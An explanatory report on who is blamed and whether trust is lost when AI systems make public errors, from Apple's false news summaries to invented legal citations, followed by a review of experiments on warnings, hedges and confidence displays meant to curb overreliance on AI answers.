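When an AI mistake becomes public, complaints, press reports and court rulings often record who noticed it, whom they blamed and what the host did. In the best-known incidents, critics and courts mostly blamed the company or professional that had passed on the AI's words. It is less clear whether anyone lost trust, because nobody seems to have measured it afterwards.

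Legal liability, public criticism and lost trust can occur separately. A host is legally liable if a court or tribunal can make it pay compensation or stop repeating a false statement. Public criticism is what people openly say about whoever they think is at fault. Lost trust may leave no record. The bank's customer might win compensation and keep her account, or she might stop believing the Evening Gazette without complaining to anyone.

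| Incident | System | Host | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news alerts, 2024–25 | Apple's AI | Apple | The BBC and other news outlets |
| Wrong advice on fares, 2022 | Website chatbot | Air Canada | Air Canada's own fare policy |
| Invented books, 2025 | A freelance writer's AI tool | Two American newspapers | Real novelists |
| Invented quotation, reported in 2024 | Probably a chatbot | A little-known website | An Oxford academic |

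### False headlines under the BBC's name

On some iPhones, Apple's AI can combine several notifications from an app into one short summary. In December 2024, the BBC sent an alert about an "angry outburst outside court" by Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive. Apple's summary for some readers was "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment at the time, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*.

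More errors followed on 3 January. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reports that one summary named Luke Littler as world darts champion hours before the final began, and another falsely claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Three days later, Apple promised an update to make it clearer when its AI had written a summary. Press organisations thought this was too little, and Reporters Without Borders objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users". Later that month, Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

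The critics the BBC quoted blamed Apple, but they were mostly journalists and press groups who knew how the alerts were produced. The alerts appeared to come from the BBC's app, so a reader who saw only the false headline might have thought the BBC had written it.

An analysis in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* concluded that the false headlines were harming the BBC's reputation, but gave no measurements. A national survey might well have missed the effect, because the feature was optional and worked only on recent iPhones. If 5% of adults had seen a false headline and a tenth of them had lost trust in the BBC, the share of adults who trust it would have fallen by half a percentage point, well within the margin of error of a survey of 2,000 people.

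Apple brought the news summaries back in 2025 with a label and, according to AppleInsider, a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." A month after the full release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* found no reports of new controversy. The summaries may have improved, or people may have stopped reporting the errors.

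### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis. Air Canada did not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy.

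When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the answer, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they turned down. The dispute went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The press reported on it after the decision in February 2024, 15 months after the chatbot's mistake.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but had not explained why. The tribunal summarised this position as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and the decision is best known for rejecting that idea. The tribunal also found that customers should not have to check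 one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

To win, Moffatt had to show that they had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. Their opinion of the airline afterwards made no difference. Liability therefore doesn't measure lost trust. For example, if the bank's customer discovers the real limit of the deposit guarantee while the bank is still solvent, she has lost no money and would probably have little to claim, but she may already trust the bank less.

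As Business Law Today points out, the decision came from a tribunal, not a court. The chatbot may not have used generative AI, because the conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, because it treated a chatbot's answer like any other text on the website.

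### Books that did not exist

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a supplement that recommended 15 books for the summer, most of which did not exist, although their listed authors were real. One of the invented books was *Tidewater*, attributed to Isabel Allende. Readers noticed, and a photograph of the list spread on social media. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, then admitted to 404 Media that he had used AI (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025), he had not checked the output, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also distributed the supplement.

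Several people could have caught the mistake. Buscaglia wrote the list for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers. An executive at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement (follow-up report quoted in Willison, 2025). Chicago Public Media did not normally review such inserts, mainly because they came from another newspaper publisher.

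Buscaglia took all the blame for the AI-generated summer reading list. In NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, he says the mistake "has nothing to do with the Sun-Times" and that he betrayed its trust. King Features fired him. Melissa Bell, the head of Chicago Public Media, still accepted some responsibility on the newspaper's behalf. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* quotes her as saying it was unacceptable to print inaccurate content and equally unacceptable not to tell readers that it came from outside the newsroom. Subscribers did not have to pay for that edition.

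The AI attracted little of the blame. Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, describes Bell's apology as an account of a "litany of human errors". Readers could not tell from the page that AI was involved, so the newspaper's reputation was the first at risk. PEN America, an organisation that defends free expression, quotes Buscaglia's regret that the episode also "reflects poorly on journalists" who make sure their stories are accurate.

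Subscription records could show whether readers lost enough trust to cancel. Researchers could compare cancellations before and after 18 May at the newspapers that carried the supplement and at similar newspapers that did not. But the result would combine the effects of the mistake, the publicity and the apology, and many disappointed readers may have kept their subscriptions for other coverage, such as sports.

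### Invented words from a real academic

Allende probably lost little by getting credit for a novel she had not written. A false quotation can do more harm, because it attributes an opinion to someone. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes a case involving co-author Reuben Binns, who studies computing at Oxford. He learned of an article on a website called The Enlightened Mindset about whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in Harry Potter films. It quoted Binns, "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge", on robots' inability to feel emotions. He could not recall ever speaking to the website or hearing of it before.

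Binns and Edwards assume ChatGPT wrote the quotation but acknowledge they have no proof. The remark was so bland that few readers would have questioned it. The case is known in such detail because Binns wrote about it. He and Edwards thought the main risk to his reputation was being associated with a dubious website.

They considered whom he might sue. The website was the obvious choice, but its owners could be abroad, hard to identify and short of money, and stopping the website would not stop ChatGPT from inventing the same words again. Suing ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, would be more useful, but no court in Britain, the United States or the European Union had yet decided whether the provider of a language model counts as the publisher of what the model writes.

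Other false claims were more damaging. ChatGPT falsely named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. Hood took legal action against OpenAI but apparently dropped it in February 2024. That outcome does not show whether anyone who read the accusation still believed it.

### A ruling against Google

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results (LG München I, 2026). An Overview had wrongly said that a publishing house ran subscription scams under changing names, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026).

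The affected publishers had first complained to Google. According to a translation of the judgment from PPC Land (2026), Google replied that it could not process the complaint as submitted and referred them to an online form. After they filled it in, Google asked for more information. The publishers then obtained a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that AI Overviews use their own words, that the ones in this case contained claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them as ordinary search results would leave the victims without a legal remedy. An English judge had reached the opposite result in a 2009 case that Binns and Edwards discuss. Google's search results had shown words like "scam" next to a training company's name, and the judge held that Google was not the publisher, largely because the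 process was automatic.

Google told a Munich court that most users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked sources, PC Gamer reports. That may be true of most users, but a large minority in the AOP survey did not know that AI can fabricate information. The court held that giving users the chance to check a false statement does not normally excuse it. By pointing to a link, Air Canada had in effect also argued that people should have trusted its AI less, and it lost too.

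The decision is not final. Google told reporters it would appeal, according to ASIS International, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the ruling and a Berlin decision from a few days later as part of an emerging debate. The ruling concerned false claims about a company, so a newspaper that an AI wrongly names as its source would still have to persuade a court that the false credit violated its rights.

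### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent court rulings, and courts hold lawyers responsible for citing them. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six rulings that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by them when challenged. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge falsely named as the author of an invented ruling.

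Those letters are a rare example of a court making someone inform the falsely named sources. In January 2026, New York judge Linda Kevins also warned that invented rulings could damage the reputation of the judges and courts they name, as quoted in The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, had recorded 2,334 cases of AI-invented material in court by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly number fell from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI. His count leaves out most cases without a court finding that someone relied on invented material, and it covers the United States best because court records are easier to obtain there. The barrister Matthew Lee's separate British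 count, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Lawyers can cite an invented case without opening a chatbot. A senior British prosecutor apparently took one from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". American courts have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice invented citations in their opponents' filings, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*.

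A judge can lose trust in a lawyer without rejecting the lawyer's whole argument. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of what he asked for. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that a lawyer's credibility may be "in tatters" after such a mistake, yet some still win because they are right on the merits. These judges can check each citation and argument themselves, so they can avoid blanket distrust more easily than the bank's customer can.

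### Which mistakes become cases

Blanchard and colleagues conclude from *Moffatt* and the penalties for lawyers that responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not just on whether they disclose that it may be wrong. Their conclusion fits attribution theory, but the rulings are poor evidence that the public assigns blame the same way. The law required the tribunal in *Moffatt* to ask whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

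The incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of AI mistakes. The BBC could report its own complaint to a large audience. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and spent over a year pursuing a refund. Anyone who searched for *Tidewater* could find that Allende had not written it, and Binns already worked on the subject. A mistake that is hard to prove, or that affects someone with less time or influence, is much less likely to be documented.

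Apple's summaries give some idea of how many mistakes go unrecorded. The 9to5Mac writer used to see about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps. If even a small share of other users saw as many, the false headlines that made the news were a tiny fraction of all the inaccurate summaries.

Selection can also distort who seems to get the blame. Suppose chatbots mislead 1,000 customers, and 300 blame the company while 700 blame themselves for not checking. If 1% of those who blame the company take it to a tribunal, and nobody else does, there will be three cases. The customer blames the company in all three, although only 30% of the misled customers did.

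A host could avoid this problem by studying mistakes that never became public. The bank could search its chatbot's records for wrong answers about the deposit guarantee and write to the customers who received them, sending the letters in random order over several days. During that time, it could survey customers who had just read their letter and customers who had not yet received one, and compare their trust in the chatbot, the bank and the Evening Gazette.

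## Experiments on warnings that AI can make mistakes

The organisation behind an AI can warn people that the AI can make mistakes, as Apple did when it brought back its news summaries. In some experiments, warnings helped people reject wrong answers, mostly when the errors were easy to recognise. In others, warnings changed little, and some attempts to make people more sceptical led them to reject right answers too.

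A *general warning* applies to every answer, like the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A *targeted warning* names a kind of answer that is often wrong. For example, the bank could tell customers that its chatbot often gets legal limits wrong. *Training* takes place before people use a system and may teach them how it works, where it fails or how to check its answers.

### Why a general warning doesn't help with sorting

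Suppose the bank's customer thinks the chatbot is 95% likely to be right about opening hours and 80% likely to be right about legal limits, and acts on any answer she thinks is at least 70% likely to be right. A notice then persuades her that the chatbot makes twice as many mistakes as she had thought, so her estimates fall to 90% and 60%. She now ignores all its answers about legal limits, including the right ones. The notice appears under both right and wrong answers, so it can't help her tell them apart.

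It might still help indirectly by prompting her to look for the real limit or use something she already knows. A general warning should therefore work best on errors that people can recognise once they look.

Whether a warning improves decisions depends partly on how often the system is right. Suppose it lowers the share of right answers that people accept by r percentage points, and the share of wrong answers by w points. If a proportion p of the answers is right, the number of good decisions per 100 answers changes by

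(1 − p)w − pr

which is a gain only if p is below w/(w + r). In the example of 100 answers, blanket distrust lowered both shares by 20 points, so it could have helped only with a system that was wrong more than half the time. The formula treats both kinds of bad decision as equally costly. Believing a wrong figure for the deposit guarantee could cost far more than ignoring a right one, and a warning that fails this test might then still be worthwhile.

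### A reminder, highlighting and an unstated answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. The researchers asked 400 online workers to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good, and paid a bonus for correct answers.

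One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a general warning to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw an argument or calculation that stopped just before the answer, so they had to work out the model's recommendation.

The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it, and advice counts as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own guess.

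| | Logic: right advice | Logic: wrong advice | Jars: good advice | Jars: bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, the reminder led people to follow less wrong advice and, if anything, more right advice. Highlighting and unstated answers led people to follow less of both, although the drops for right advice could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, highlighting would improve decisions only if less than 56% of the advice that contradicted people was right, and unstated answers only if less than 70% was.

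The results for the jars were less encouraging. Leaving out the final number made people ignore good and bad advice alike, perhaps because they didn't think the sum was worth doing. The reminder and the highlighting had no significant effect on whether people moved towards the advice at all. But highlighting reduced how often they adopted good advice completely or almost completely, from 47% of the time with ordinary advice to 30%.

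The reminder's success on the logic questions is also less certain than it looks. The result rests on two questions, and the drop in how often people followed wrong advice was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Bo and colleagues tested whether each method improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, using several definitions of following for the jars. Only one of these twelve comparisons was significant, the one for the reminder on the logic questions (p = 0.04), which is close to the number expected by chance. No group's final answers were significantly more accurate than those of people given ordinary advice. Across all groups, people got 46% of the logic questions right after seeing the advice, and would have got 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

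It is not clear how the reminder helped, if it did. People who saw it spent only slightly more time on the advice than those who did not, so it can't have prompted much checking.

People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw ordinary advice did, and said it gave them less confidence. The highlighting did not clearly improve how people used the system.

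### Errors that people can recognise

A general warning worked better in an experiment where many of the errors were obvious. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from an older ChatGPT model. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle invention and six a blatant one. For one question, the true answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet and the blatant one was neon green. Half the participants also saw a notice that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

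| Average accuracy rating, out of 5 | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle inventions | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant inventions | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in wrong answers but not in correct ones. The effect was small, and even with the warning people recognised 32% of the subtle fabrications as inaccurate. They "liked" and shared false answers as often as before, but "disliked" more of them.

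The ratings given without a warning show that these participants could already tell the three kinds of answer apart to some extent. The notice seems to have made them act on doubts they already had. The researchers had also asked them to rate accuracy, whereas the bank's customer wants to know how much of her money is safe and may not be thinking about accuracy at all.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) also used a task with visible errors. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI helped with the first 60 samples but kept making the same kind of mistake. Participants then judged 25 more samples alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

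In one experiment, 175 students read that the AI was 20% wrong, that it was 80% correct, or nothing about its accuracy. Emphasising errors did more than emphasising accuracy to stop people following the AI's wrong suggestions and copying its bias. Both descriptions contain the same information, so the difference must come from what people paid attention to. In another experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and biases also reduced how much of the AI's bias people picked up. But in a third, people who had the AI's help and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. Someone who can easily do a task alone may be better off with no assistant than with an unreliable one that carries a warning.

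### Errors that people cannot recognise

A warning about mistakes had little effect on whether medical students changed their diagnoses in a randomised trial reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). The 186 students each diagnosed three written cases by choosing between two conditions. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued that the other condition was correct. Half of them also saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the notice changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

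The researchers wrote every case to fit both conditions, so neither diagnosis was clearly right. The trial found no change in how often students accepted the AI's advice, but it could not show whether they became better at judging it. It is also less conclusive than its title suggests, because the results are compatible with the notice halving the odds that a student would switch or more than doubling them.

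Kıyak and colleagues think the students trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance further. The students moved towards its advice only about half as much as people in earlier research on advice did. Alternatively, the notice may have been nothing new to them. ChatGPT shows it to users all the time, so students who saw no notice in the trial probably knew the message anyway.

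*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a longer, more detailed warning would work better. Participants read a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT, arguing that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, some participants first read a 174-word passage about why AI produces biased and false information, while others saw ChatGPT's usual notice after the article. Everyone then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how far they agreed with claims like those in the article.

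The passage lowered trust in AI but had no significant effect on agreement with the article. The usual notice affected neither trust nor agreement. People may have become more suspicious of AI but not known enough economics to see what was wrong with these arguments.

A second experiment, with 620 people, used an article with invented experts and statistics. Some participants read a longer passage discrediting AI before the article, some read a 77-word correction afterwards, and some read both. The correction said that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading and briefly explained the criticisms. It significantly reduced the article's influence, and adding the passage about AI reduced it further. The passage alone again lowered trust in AI, but its effect on agreement with the article fell just short of significance (p = 0.07) and did not differ significantly from the correction's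 effect. These results therefore do not show that discrediting AI does nothing to protect people from false claims.

Both experiments tested whether people accepted false claims, but not whether they rejected true ones. The general fall in trust suggests that people might have rejected accurate information if the AI had given it to them next. The correction by itself did not significantly lower trust in AI, even though it told people that an AI-written article had misled them. Correcting a particular mistake may therefore damage trust in AI as a whole less than a general warning about AI's weaknesses.

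Telling people to be sceptical can make their decisions worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images, for instance into real photographs and AI-generated fakes, with advice from a simulated AI that became much less accurate for part of the session. The researchers told some of them to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. These participants did worse than the others.

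### Doubt, checking and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, checking and reliance, and they recorded which of these each earlier study had examined. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and only two examined scepticism. None examined all three.

They list only reliance for the studies by Bo, Kıyak and Spearing and their colleagues. That seems strict for Spearing's study, because its rating of trust in AI is close to a measure of scepticism. Spearing's study is the best evidence here that people can become more doubtful of AI and still believe what it tells them. The medical trial also provides weak evidence of this. Among students who kept their own diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not. That difference could be due to chance, but if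 it is real, the notice made students think harder without changing how many switched diagnosis.

None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed tested whether people check answers on some subjects more carefully than others. It is therefore unclear whether the bank's customer would be warier of an answer about a legal limit than of one about opening hours, though she would have good reason to be.

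An organisation that posts a warning often advertises the same system as reliable, which may undo the warning's effect. Nobody seems to have studied whether users see the warning as honest or as a way for the organisation to protect itself. A bank's customer, for example, might think better of the bank for warning her, or might wonder why it offers a chatbot it doesn't stand behind.

### Telling people where a system fails

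A targeted warning gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 people identified birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. Some had no AI, some had a simulated AI that they believed was 90% accurate, and some had the same AI and saw a description of a weakness whenever it was relevant, for example that the AI confused two species 80% of the time.

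Each participant answered a yes-or-no question about each of 30 hotel reviews. The AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary reviews, two of the five in one difficult group and one of the five in another. Someone who knew only its overall record, 22 right out of 30, would do best to accept every answer and get 73% correct. Someone who knew its record for each group could accept its answers on the ordinary reviews and choose the opposite on the difficult ones, getting 26 correct, or 87%.

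People did not use the descriptions this way. With reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference in either difficult group. Participants were bad at spotting fake reviews themselves, and apparently few realised that an adviser who is usually wrong about a yes-or-no question is still useful.

Across the three tasks, the descriptions clearly helped people catch errors in only one of the six difficult groups, the one containing red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People could tell these birds apart well enough without AI, did worse when the AI misled them, and recovered when they were also told that it often confused the two. They then accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers about woodpeckers, and there was no sign that they rejected more of its right answers about other birds.

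Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that people relied more on the AI for items without a description. This would make sense, because if a system flags its weak spots, people can infer that it is more reliable elsewhere. But people who saw descriptions did not differ significantly from people who had the AI alone, either on these items or in overall accuracy on any task. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly either, so a host might be able to disclose a system's weaknesses without reducing people's trust in it much.

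Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted information promising but note that there is little evidence so far. The woodpecker results suggest that it works when people know enough to replace the AI's answer with a better one. A warning about legal limits would help the bank's customer more if it included the phone number of someone who knows those limits.

### Lessons in advance

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a short lesson that had the opposite effect from the one its designers wanted. Nineteen Estonian pupils in their last year of school spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, while another 17 read only a brief introduction. Both groups were then given eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong.

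| Share of ChatGPT's solutions accepted | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong solutions | 56% | 49% |

The fall for right solutions was statistically significant, but the fall for wrong ones could be due to chance. If both are real, the lesson would improve decisions only with a system that was right less than 29% of the time. The pupils who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but they were no better at finding the mistakes in its mathematics.

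The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 36 pupils, and other lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a text that took five minutes to read reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. This was closer to a targeted warning, since it told people when to be careful. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that teaching students about AI improved how they regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

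### Doubting true news as well

According to *Echoes of Doubt*, warnings about misinformation can also lead people to mistake true information for false, even when they get better at recognising falsehoods. Nahar and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 with contrasting results. Martel and Rand found that warning labels reduced belief in false stories, while van der Meer and colleagues found that exposure to warnings reduced trust in genuine news.

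Authorship labels can have a similar effect. Spearing and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as written by AI, whether the headlines were true or false. A label that appears only on stories fact-checkers have rejected helps readers tell true from false, but an AI-authorship label does so only if AI-written stories are wrong more often than others.

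Lost belief in true stories matters more when most stories are true. If 95% of the stories people see are accurate, a one-point fall in belief in true stories cancels out a 19-point fall in belief in false ones. The same calculation applies to AI as it improves. The best chatbot in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues was right 95.6% of the time. For every extra 1% of its right answers that a warning made people reject, the warning would have to stop them accepting about 22% of its wrong answers to break even.

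## Experiments on confidence displays and source links

A *confidence display* is a number, label, highlight or phrase that shows how sure the system is of an answer. Confidence displays and source links can change from one answer to the next, while a general warning stays the same. In experiments, links to accurate sources and highlights on doubtful facts helped people reject wrong answers. Explanations and confident wording made people more willing to believe both right and wrong answers. Some displays changed people's trust in an answer without improving their decisions.

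### What calibrated confidence means

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated chatbot shows 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time.

Suppose three banks' chatbots answer the same 100 questions, and all three get the same 80 right. They differ only in the confidence they show:

| Chatbot | Confidence on 75 answers (72 right) | Confidence on the other 25 (8 right) | Calibration error | AUC |
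|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96% | 32% | 0 | 0.875 |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 99% | 80% | 14 points | 0.875 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level of confidence. For the third chatbot it is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 48, or about 14 percentage points. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

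Customers of the first bank can make 89 good decisions by accepting the 75 high-confidence answers and rejecting the rest. The second chatbot is just as well calibrated, but its display doesn't help customers choose between answers, so they do best by accepting everything, which gives 80 good decisions. The third is overconfident. Customers who take its 80% literally will also accept everything, but those who learn that its 80% means "probably wrong" can do as well as customers of the first bank.

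Players in the betting game learned such a pattern, but they found out after every question whether the AI had been right. Without that feedback, people have to go by what the display seems to mean. The display therefore helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers and people read it as intended.

Current models resemble the third chatbot more than the first. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Their confidence therefore varies less than their accuracy.

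### An early test with a calibrated score

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied confidence scores before chatbots were common. They asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, using details such as age and occupation. A statistical model assisted them, and some participants also saw accurate figures for how many times out of ten it was right about similar individuals. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

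Seeing the confidence score led people to trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their predictions more accurate. One reason is that the model always picked the more likely of two outcomes, so its confidence never fell below 50%. Replacing a low-confidence prediction with a person's own helps only if the person is more likely than the model to be right. If the model is right in 60% of its low-confidence cases and the person would be right in 55%, using the person's predictions in 100 of those cases would give five fewer correct predictions on average.

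Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that people may need knowledge the model lacks. In a second experiment, they showed people how much each detail had contributed to a prediction, which had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the model at the right times. Only nine people took part in each version of the first experiment, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

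Chatbots can express confidence in words but often don't. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the team that created the *REL-A.I.* trivia game, tested nine language models from 2023. Only about 5% of the models' answers to ordinary exam questions expressed any certainty or doubt. When the researchers prompted the models to express certainty or doubt, 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

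In that study's version of the game, people relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time after phrases like "I'm certain it's", and about as often after a plain "It's". They seem to treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. After phrases like "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shortage of hedges partly to training, because the people who rate models' answers tend to prefer ones that don't express uncertainty.

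In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 people who answered medical questions with an AI's help. When the AI began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges like "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Perhaps "I'm not sure" shows more clearly that the system is uncertain, while "it's not clear" could mean that doctors disagree.

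This is some of the better evidence that a display can improve decisions, but if the system is wrong often enough, people could also become more accurate by rejecting more of its answers, whether right or wrong. Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its guidance for designers and warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire.

The effect of a hedge also depends on which system uses it. In *REL-A.I.*, people relied less on a moderately confident phrase such as "I believe it's" when it came from a system that usually sounded certain than when it came from one that usually sounded unsure. Zhou and colleagues also found that people relied about 10% more on answers to questions involving calculations. A phrase that suits one chatbot or subject may therefore mislead people when used with another.

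### What models know and what users think they know

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers give an internal measure of its confidence, which users don't normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this confidence comes across in a model's explanations. In the first experiments, 122 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

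| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A small version of GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence helped indicate which answers were wrong, but people could learn little of this from the explanations. People also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, which may be fewer than people expected from experience.

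Another 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. More confident phrases and longer explanations both raised people's estimates. But long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with the phrase alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

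The researchers had chosen these phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of a chatbot whose wording matches its confidence, they looked only at cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

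However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the experiments with these questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

Each question had four options, so an answer with low confidence could still be the best one available. If the model's choice has a 40% chance of being right, the other three have an average chance of 20% each, so someone who can't tell those three apart should keep the model's choice. The bank's customer, by contrast, can look up the deposit guarantee limit or call the bank if the chatbot shows low confidence in its answer.

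### Confidence in other languages

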